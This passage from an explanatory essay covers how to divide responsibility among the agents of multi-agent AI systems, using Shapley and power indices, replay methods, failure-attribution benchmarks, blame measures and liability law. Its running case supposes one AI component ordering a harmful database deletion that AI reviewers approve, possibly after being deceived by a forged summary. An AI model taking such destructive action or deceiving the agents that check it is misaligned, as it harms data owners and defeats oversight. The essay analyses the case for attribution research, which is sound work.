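| one error | 0.3 |
| both errors | 1 |

Each error's exact Shapley value is the average of 0.3 − 0.09 and 1 − 0.3, or 0.455. Testing one step at a time would give the first error 0.91 and the second 0.70. The first value is higher because redrawing the first error also redraws the second. The two effects sum to 1.61, well above the true total of 0.91. The rule that picks the latest effective step would identify only the second error, although the two are equally necessary.

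The test results show that the arithmetic works, but the choice of baseline limits the conclusions it supports about responsibility. Redrawing an action from the same model measures how much the outcome depended on an unlucky draw. But like any substitute that repeats the original mistake, it misses errors the model makes consistently. If each of the two steps would repeat its error 95% of the time, the total to divide falls to about 0.10. Instead of redrawing the action, the software can force the correct one.

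Replay also has practical limits. Hosted models can give different answers even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, so the software reports how often a replayed action matches the original. Replay works only with simulated tools, because real ones could repeat their effects, such as issuing a second refund. The number of reruns also grows quickly. A run of 40 steps, with 100 random orders and ten reruns per coalition, would take about 41,000 reruns.

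### When the agent is not the cause

A method that can change only an agent's steps can assign blame only to the agent. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) measures the effect of this limitation in a simulation of payment systems. In one scenario, an agent waits for confirmation that a customer's payment has settled, never receives it, and closes the case. The payment had settled, but the confirmation was lost.

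Sharma built 545 episodes with known causes. In 169 of them, a single message fault caused the loss. In 126, two faults caused it together, and neither was harmful alone. In 70, either of two faults was enough to cause it. In the other 180, the agent lost money but no fault contributed. Every episode also contained harmless faults as distractors. Without them, blaming the earliest faulty message had scored 100%, because there were no harmless faults to blame by mistake.

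The first four columns of figures show how often each method's top-ranked cause was correct. The last two show how much of the loss caused by faults disappeared once what the method identified was repaired, and how many replays the method needed per episode.

| Method | One fault | Two faults needed | Either fault enough | Agent's error | Loss removed | Replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the agent's last irreversible action | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
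| Blame the earliest late or missing message | 7% | 13% | 53% | 0% | 12.5% | 1.0 |
| Change the agent's steps only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 70.5 |
| Repair one message at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82.4% | 8.4 |
| Find the smallest set of repairs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Shapley over messages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

The method limited to the agent's steps wrongly attributed $114,383 of losses to the agent. Sharma wrote this method as a simplified stand-in, so its scores are not those of *Causal Agent Replay* itself. Sharma acknowledges that it fails on message faults because its design gives it no way to identify a message as a cause. The same failure would occur in the running case if a faulty monitoring tool had misled the reviewers and the investigator had left the tool off the list of components.

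Repairing one message at a time failed whenever either fault alone could cause the loss, for the same reason that the but-for test fails in the running case. In 27.8% of episodes with fault-caused losses that Sharma had not planted, the effects of the separate repairs did not add up to the total effect.

The scores in the last two rows are perfect because the simulation is deterministic and the agents are fixed programs, so one replay always gives the exact answer. With language-model agents, each of the 280 replays would have to become a batch of reruns.

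Finding the smallest set of repairs takes little compute because the search stops at the first set that works, but for the same reason it doesn't apportion responsibility. In one episode, a $28 loss required both a dropped message and a reordered one. The Shapley value assigned $14 to each, while a search for the smallest repair can return just one of them. In the running case, the search would return component 1 and two of the four reviewers, and which two would depend on the order of the search. To get Deegan-Packel or Holler shares, an investigator would have to find all six such sets for prevention, or all five minimal winning coalitions for causation.

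Neither Shah nor Sharma computes those shares. Biradar and colleagues compute them in experiments, but only for classifiers, so their results don't show how misjudged reruns of agents would affect the two indices.

### Asking a model to read the log

Reading the log takes much less computation than rerunning the system. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the task of automatically finding the agent and step responsible for a failure, along with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems of language-model agents. The correct answer for each failure is its decisive error, the step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the annotators choose the earliest.

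Researchers report step accuracy, which is how often a method finds the exact step that caused a failure, and agent accuracy, which is how often it finds the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may speak many times, so a method can identify the right agent for the wrong reason.

The table gives results for the benchmark's 58 failures of a hand-built system and 126 failures of automatically generated systems. All figures except those in the fourth row come from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), whose method is in the last row.

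| Method | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Model reads the whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Model reads the log step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Causal inference with Shapley values (2025) | 56.8% | 18.2% | 48.5% | 36.2% |
| Tracing how errors spread (2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

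Simply asking a model to find the decisive step worked about as well as guessing. Much of this evidence comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so it doesn't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. But newer models are not always better at the task. When Liao and colleagues ran their method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B or GLM-4.7 instead of GPT-4o, step accuracy fell to 25–29% on the hand-built system and to about 40% on the others.

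Their method starts from the visible failure and works backwards through the messages that led to it. It selects up to four suspect steps, then asks a model whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed, without rerunning the system. On the hand-built system, its step accuracy is 3.45 percentage points above the previous best, which means it finds the right step in two more failures.

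The fourth row comes from *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025). They reconstruct which agents' performance depended on which others, then multiply each agent's Shapley value by the improvement they would expect if that agent had performed normally. A second module searches for the decisive step. Removing the Shapley values lowered step accuracy on the generated systems from 36.2% to 24.5% and agent accuracy from 48.5% to 42.1%.

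Even so, on those systems the full method identified the right agent less often than a model that read the whole log. The paper also splits the 184 failures 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets, which would leave only about 18 for testing. Its description of the method doesn't define what a coalition of agents is worth, so its Shapley values are hard to interpret as shares of responsibility.

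The diagnoses were nonetheless useful for repair. Ma and colleagues took 50 failed runs, had a model fix the step that their method had identified, and restarted each run from there. The success rate rose from 15.4 to 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after random changes. Diagnoses that are often wrong can be good enough for repair, because a failed repair only means trying again. A wrong diagnosis is more serious when it is used to bill an operator.

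*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) combines logs with reruns. It repeats the task many times and uses the variation between runs to estimate how likely each action is to be responsible for the failure. This method did better than 12 others on Who&When. Liao and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it needs the correct answer to the task. That requirement is a drawback when diagnosing a research assistant, but much less of one when an agent may have deleted a database, because anyone can check whether the database still exists.

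Newer benchmarks cover more than one system design and kind of answer. Who&When Pro, which *BLADE* (2026) uses, includes agents that debate and agents that work in a pipeline, with both natural and deliberately injected failures. Aegis-Bench tests whether a model can identify each faulty agent and its type of error. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports low scores on this task. The best model without special training reached an F1 score of 7.6 out of 100 for complete pairs of agent and error, and specially trained models reached 12.2. Scores for identifying the agent alone were much higher, up to 53.6 without special training.

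Incomplete logs may be part of the difficulty. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that existing benchmarks record what agents wrote but leave out the inputs and context that developers use to debug a system. In the running case, a log with only the word "approved" four times could not show whether the reviewers had read a forged summary.

### One failure, several correct answers

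*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that each failure has one correct attribution. Three experts independently examined 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one example, the experts disagreed because one expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code.

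The benchmark by In and colleagues ranks steps by how many experts marked them, and scores a model by how closely its ranking matches, with 1 for a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-built systems and 0.79 on generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining answers from different companies' models raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. This is plausible, although the new score also gives partial credit, which exact-match accuracy does not.

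The number of experts who mark a step measures their agreement, not the step's share of responsibility. Three experts might mark an obvious but minor error, while only one marks a subtle error that decided the outcome. Some of the disagreement is also about what the agents should have done, which neither logs nor reruns can settle. Investigators can reduce this disagreement by asking the experts to apply a written standard of correct behaviour.

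Causation alone can also produce several correct answers. When a harm requires two errors, correcting either would have prevented it. The Who&When rule then selects the earlier error, Shah's rule for single steps selects the later one, and the Shapley value divides responsibility between them. In the running case, correcting only one component would not have saved the database, so there is no decisive error. A model that blames component 1 or a reviewer would therefore be wrong by the benchmark's definition.

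## Turning causal shares into blame or payment

Suppose an investigator assigns component 1 a Shapley share of 3/5 and each reviewer a share of 1/10. These shares measure how much each component's acts contributed to the deletion. Blame also depends on what each component knew and what its role required, and payment depends on who is responsible for that component.

Braham and van Hees give an example in which two people have equal causal shares but unequal responsibility. A junior officer wrongly orders soldiers to execute a prisoner of war, and a senior officer who is present stays silent. The soldiers would have obeyed the senior officer if the two had disagreed. The order and the silence were both necessary for the killing, so each officer gets a causal share of one half. But Braham and van Hees hold the senior officer more responsible, because that officer had the authority to stop it.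 A supervising agent that can cancel any command but lets a harmful one through is in a similar position.

Someone can also deserve blame without any causal share, such as the voter in their example whose 15 votes for a harmful proposal made no difference. They suggest it may be enough for blame that those votes would have mattered if others had voted differently.

They conclude that a causal index can rank people by responsibility only if their acts are equally culpable, or if responsibility means causal contribution. Otherwise we also have to consider initiative, authority, what each party stood to gain, and how freely it acted. In the running case, the shares could serve as degrees of blame if all five components neglected the same obvious check, but not if one of them deceived the others.

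### Adding beliefs and costs

Friedenberg and Halpern build two of the missing considerations into their measure: what an agent believed, and what it would have cost to act differently. For a single agent, they compare what it did with each alternative and take the highest value of

$$\delta \times \frac{N - c}{N}.$$

Here $\delta$ is how much the alternative would have lowered the probability of the bad outcome, according to the agent's beliefs, and $c$ is the alternative's extra cost. $N$ is larger than any possible cost and determines how much costs matter. An agent that believed it could change nothing gets zero, and one that could have helped only at enormous cost gets little. As with the degree of blame, we can use the beliefs the agent should have had instead of its actual ones, so a drunk driver who felt perfectly safe is still to blame.

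For a group, the cost includes what its members would have had to do to coordinate. The 100 fishermen who ruined their lake bear little blame as a group if no two of them share a language, but they bear a lot of blame if they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing. The Shapley value then divides the full group's blame among its members.

The seven-member committee that failed to pass a good bill shows how the calculation works. The bill needed four votes. Member 1 voted no and believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that each member who applied social pressure, at a cost of 100, would raise everyone else's chance by five percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000. Setting $N$ to 5,000 reproduces the paper's results:

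1. Without any pressure, the bill had a 0.544 chance of passing.
2. If all seven members had applied pressure, the chance would have been 0.998, a gain of 0.453 at a cost of 700. The committee's blameworthiness is therefore 0.453 × 4,300/5,000, or 0.390.
3. Acting alone, member 1 could have changed her vote and applied pressure, which gives 0.196. Joining the other six would have added only 0.003 to what they could achieve. Averaging her contribution over groups of every size gives her 0.073.

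The table shows how the results change with a member's beliefs, costs and vote.

| Member | Difference from member 1 | Committee's blame | Member's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | changing her own vote would have cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | thought pressure raised each chance by only three points per person | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | thought pressure cost 150 per person | 0.361 | 0.068 |
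| 5 | thought the others had a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 3 gets more blame than member 1, although the committee gets less, because her own vote matters more when pressure works badly. Member 6 gets some blame despite voting for the bill, since she could have pressed the others to do the same. A power index that compares each member's vote with the correct one would give her no blame.

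Each row relies on a different member's beliefs, so the last column does not add up to the committee's blame. Dividing a single total into shares requires using one set of beliefs for every row, such as those of a competent reviewer with the same information.

In the running case, suppose that everyone knew the deletion was harmful and could coordinate freely. Component 1 could have held back its order at no cost, while a proper check would have cost each reviewer a tenth of $N$. Saving the database would have required component 1 and any two reviewers, so the total blame is 0.8, of which component 1 gets 0.48 and each reviewer 0.08. Raising the cost of reviewer 5's check to half of $N$ lowers that reviewer's blame to 0.04 and component 1's to 0.44, and raises each other reviewer's to 0.107.

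The weak point is $N$, which sets how much expense excuses a failure to act. Doubling it raises the total from 0.8 to 0.9, and somebody has to choose its value because it cannot be determined from logs.

### How people divide responsibility

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary judgements follow any of these measures. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) studied how two factors, pivotality and criticality, influence these judgements. A player is pivotal if changing that player's result would have changed the team's, and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures how close a player came to being pivotal. Criticality here means how important the player seemed before anyone acted, which is different from being critical in a coalition.

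Forty online participants judged a player, A, in a team game where each player had to click on a moving dot often enough. Some teams needed every player to succeed, some needed only one, and others had mixed rules. Participants first rated how critical A was, then how responsible A was for the team's result.

Responsibility ratings depended on both how critical A seemed and how close A was to being pivotal. With A's criticality unchanged, the average rating rose from 48 when A was two changes away from being pivotal to between 82 and 90 when A was pivotal. In two situations where A was equally close to being pivotal, the rating was 25 when A seemed less critical and 66 when A seemed more critical.

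| Model | Correlation with responsibility ratings |
|---|---|
| Probability of being pivotal | 0.59 |
| Criticality | 0.67 |
| But-for test | 0.74 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.77 |
| Criticality and degree of responsibility combined | 0.90 |

The first model, which did worst, is in effect the absolute Banzhaf index, because it assumes that the other players are equally likely to succeed or fail. Combining criticality with the but-for test gave 0.89, so the data hardly distinguish that test from the degree of responsibility.

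One result contradicts all the measures. When all four players failed, participants held A more responsible if the team had needed everyone to succeed, so that any single failure meant a loss, than if one success would have been enough. All four power indices give each player 1/4 in both cases. The degree of responsibility reverses the participants' ranking, giving A 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

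An earlier experiment by the same researchers is kinder to the power indices. A team needed players C and D to succeed, together with either A or B. When all four failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B. Here are the values that each measure gives:

| Measure | C and D, each | A and B, each |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Banzhaf, normalised | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/3 | 1/6 |
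| Holler | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first three get the order right. Holler's index does too if we count the sets of players who could have prevented the loss. But the experiments also suggest that people don't divide a fixed total of responsibility, because they are willing to hold several players highly responsible for the same result.

Weighted votes are closer to the original use of power indices. *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, by Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson, reports a laboratory experiment with 96 participants in which groups of five decision makers divided money between themselves and a group of recipients. One of the five proposed a division, which needed at least 51 of 100 votes to pass. Each recipient could then use up to 30 points to reduce the decision makers' earnings, at no cost to the recipient.

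Recipients mostly punished the proposer, and to a lesser extent the decision maker with the most votes. They took voting weights into account in only 24% of their decisions, and in about half of those they considered only who had the most votes. When one decision maker had 53 votes, that person could decide alone, so every index gives them the whole share. Yet a proposer with two votes received about a fifth of the punishment. When the weights were 23, 21, 20, 19 and 17, any three decision makers could carry the vote, so every index gives each person 1/5, but recipients directed almost all the punishment at a proposer who also had the most votes.

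Duch and colleagues remark that people don't calculate Banzhaf indices. The comparison is a little unfair to the indices, though, because making a proposal is also an act. If we count it as a separate necessary act and all five people vote in favour, the proposer's Shapley share in the last example rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

A second experiment, with 24 participants, tested whether recipients were reasoning about the proposer's bargaining power. In one version, rejecting an unfair proposal left everyone with nothing, which pressured the others to accept it, while in the other, rejection led to an equal split. When the unfair proposal passed, recipients assigned the proposer about 15 of the 30 punishment points in both versions. They assigned about as many when it failed and everyone got an equal split, even though the attempt had done no harm.

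In the third experiment, 1,004 people in the UK guessed the results of weighted votes on dividing £30 between two charities. Their guesses were closer to the proposer's preference than to that of an otherwise similar voter, and voting weight had no significant effect, except for an occasional advantage for the largest voter. People therefore seem to believe that proposers have more influence, and not merely to find them a convenient target for anger.

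Other judgements assign more blame to the last person to act. *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) describes a study in which two people each toss a coin and win $1,000 apiece if the coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails. When asked which of the two would blame the other more, 92% of participants said that Jones would blame Cooper more, although changing either toss would have changed the result. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues explain responsibility judgements about committee voters by combining a voter's causal role with what the vote suggests about their character.

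If judgements of responsibility include judgements of character, they are poor evidence about which index measures causation. An index of causation shouldn't depend on whether the person who caused a loss seems reckless. The experiments are better evidence about which divisions people will accept. An operator whose agent proposed the deletion should expect other people to blame it more than the votes alone would justify.

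### Paying the victim and dividing the bill

Joint and several liability lets an injured passenger recover the whole loss from either of two negligent drivers. The party that pays can then seek contributions from the others. Suppose the deletion cost $90,000, one company operates component 1, and another operates all four reviewers. If the victim collects everything from the reviewers' operator, that company can use the Shapley shares to argue that the other owes it $54,000. If component 1's operator is bankrupt, the reviewers' operator bears the whole loss, because the rule is meant to protect the victim from the risk that one wrongdoer cannot pay.

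Courts have no agreed formula for the second stage. The economist Bruno Deffains describes the French approach in a preface to a reprint of *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez 2016). Parties at fault contribute according to the gravity of their fault and their causal role. If none was at fault, they contribute according to causal role alone, or equally if nobody can determine their causal roles.

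*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) proposes the Shapley value as a benchmark for these claims between the parties. One of its examples comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American law on civil wrongs. Two campers each fail to put out a fire, and the fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. Neither fire was necessary for the loss, but both can still have contributed to it, and the Shapley value divides the loss equally between the campers. The other three indices would also divide it equally, so the example supports using an index more than it supports choosing the Shapley value.

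Their other paper deals with harms that build up in sequence. Suppose a driver injures a pedestrian, causing a loss of $40,000, and a doctor's mistake in treating the injury adds $60,000. The driver alone is responsible for the first $40,000, but the other $60,000 required both errors, because the doctor would not have treated the pedestrian without the accident. The Shapley value divides that $60,000 equally, so the driver pays $70,000 and the doctor $30,000.

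A weighted Shapley value can also take fault into account. If a court considers the doctor twice as much at fault as the driver, it divides the $60,000 in the ratio of 2 to 1. The doctor pays $40,000 and the driver $20,000, which brings the driver's total to $60,000. Ferey and Dehez argue that this matches the Restatement's two steps of dividing the loss by causation as far as possible and then dividing the rest by responsibility.

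*How to share joint liability* (2013), an earlier paper by the two economists, calls a division acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, and proves that the weighted Shapley values give exactly the acceptable divisions. In the example, the doctor could object to paying more than $60,000, because the harm would have been only that much smaller without the doctor's mistake. The running case has no acceptable division. The deletion would have happened even if any single component had been missing, so each operator could object to paying anything. The theorem therefore applies to harms that build up in sequence, but not to the redundant causes that make power indices necessary.

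A simple way to include fault in the running case is to multiply each causal share by a fault score and rescale. The choice of index still matters. If component 1's fault was twice as serious as each reviewer's, its operator would pay $67,500 under Shapley but about $12,900 under Holler's index. Component 1's Shapley share is already large because it could delete the database alone, so a court that also raised its fault score for having that permission would charge its operator twice for the same thing.

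Competition lawyers also have to divide compensation among the firms in a cartel. Napel and Welter (2022), in *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, argue for the Shapley value partly because it is additive, so a firm's total contribution is the same whether a court handles several losses together or separately.

Incentives to take care may not settle the choice. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that the NESS test and the Shapley value both give potential wrongdoers optimal incentives, essentially because both ensure the victim is fully compensated. The paper argues for Shapley on other grounds, including the axioms Shapley satisfies.

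No index can help if only one of two identical agents deleted the database and the logs don't show which. Deffains points out that charging each party half then overcharges the innocent one and undercharges the other. American courts have sometimes divided liability by market share when nobody could tell which manufacturer's product had injured a victim. That rule uses market share as the probability that each manufacturer caused the harm, whereas a power index assumes that we know who did what.

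### From software to the people who pay

Software can't pay damages, so a developer, a deployer or a user has to take on each component's share. The revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) determines some of the parties from whom a victim can claim compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

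The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Its manufacturer is liable for harm that a defect causes, even without fault. The maker of a component is also liable if a defect in the component made the whole product defective and the manufacturer had integrated it or agreed to its inclusion. When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. National law governs how they then divide the compensation among themselves, so the directive allows the use of a power index but doesn't require it.

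Some shares may stay with the manufacturer regardless of how an index assigns them. A manufacturer can agree by contract not to reclaim money from a small company that supplied defective software. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity, so a manufacturer that builds on a model supplied this way may have nobody to reclaim money from.

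The running case would probably fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for lost data only if they did not use it professionally. A person could claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but a company that lost its customer database would have to rely on its contracts or on national fault rules. National fault rules would usually also decide whether a deployer that only used the agent owes anything.

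How a component's share is passed on to companies affects what each company pays. Suppose that component 1 could delete the database only because its developer had trained it badly and its deployer had given it unnecessary permissions. If the two companies split component 1's Shapley share, each pays $27,000 of the $90,000. If the investigator lists the bad training and the permissions as two separate components, each company pays $18,000, and each reviewer's operator pays $13,500 instead of $9,000. The companies should agree on the method beforehand, for the same reason that they should agree on the list of components.

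A careless user may also be the victim. The directive allows courts to reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not merely because a third party contributed to the damage. An index that includes the user's carelessness could help courts decide how much to reduce compensation. Another company's share affects only later claims between businesses.

### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

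An index whose shares sum to one always assigns a share to somebody, even when it is doubtful that anyone is responsible. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) discusses a three-member committee that decides whether to interview a job candidate. The committee invites her if a majority thinks she is good enough on each of three criteria: research, teaching and administration. Member A finds fault only with her research, B only with her teaching, and C only with her administrative work. She therefore wins by two to one on every criterion, and the committee invites a candidate whom every member would have rejected. If the invitation was a mistake, Philip Pettit would say that no member is responsible for it. Braham and van Hees disagree, because each member could have done more to prevent it by voting no on every criterion, even those on which the member thought she was good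 enough.

Their answer is less convincing for AI reviewers, which operators usually want to report honestly. Suppose three reviewers assess a deletion in this way. If we compare each reviewer with one that votes no on everything, replacing any one of them would have stopped the deletion, and all four indices give each reviewer a third of the responsibility. If correct behaviour instead means reporting an honest opinion, and all three did so, replacing them changes nothing and there is no responsibility to divide among them. Responsibility then more plausibly belongs to whoever chose to count votes by criterion instead of asking each reviewer for a decision.

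Duijf and Van De Putte prove that, if members may vote dishonestly, such gaps cannot arise under monotonic rules but can arise under some others. Naumov and Tao, in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a stricter standard, under which there is a gap whenever no agent is individually responsible for an outcome. They prove that, when agents have perfect information, the only procedures without gaps are "elected dictatorships", in which the process leads to one agent who can settle the outcome. The running case has a gap by this standard, because no component could have saved the database alone.

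Eliminating every such gap would therefore require giving one agent the final say, which would remove much of the protection that several independent reviewers provide. Compensation only requires naming a company in advance that will pay the victim whichever components fail. That company can still use an index to recover money from the others, but if none of them was at fault or had agreed to contribute, it may have to bear the whole loss.
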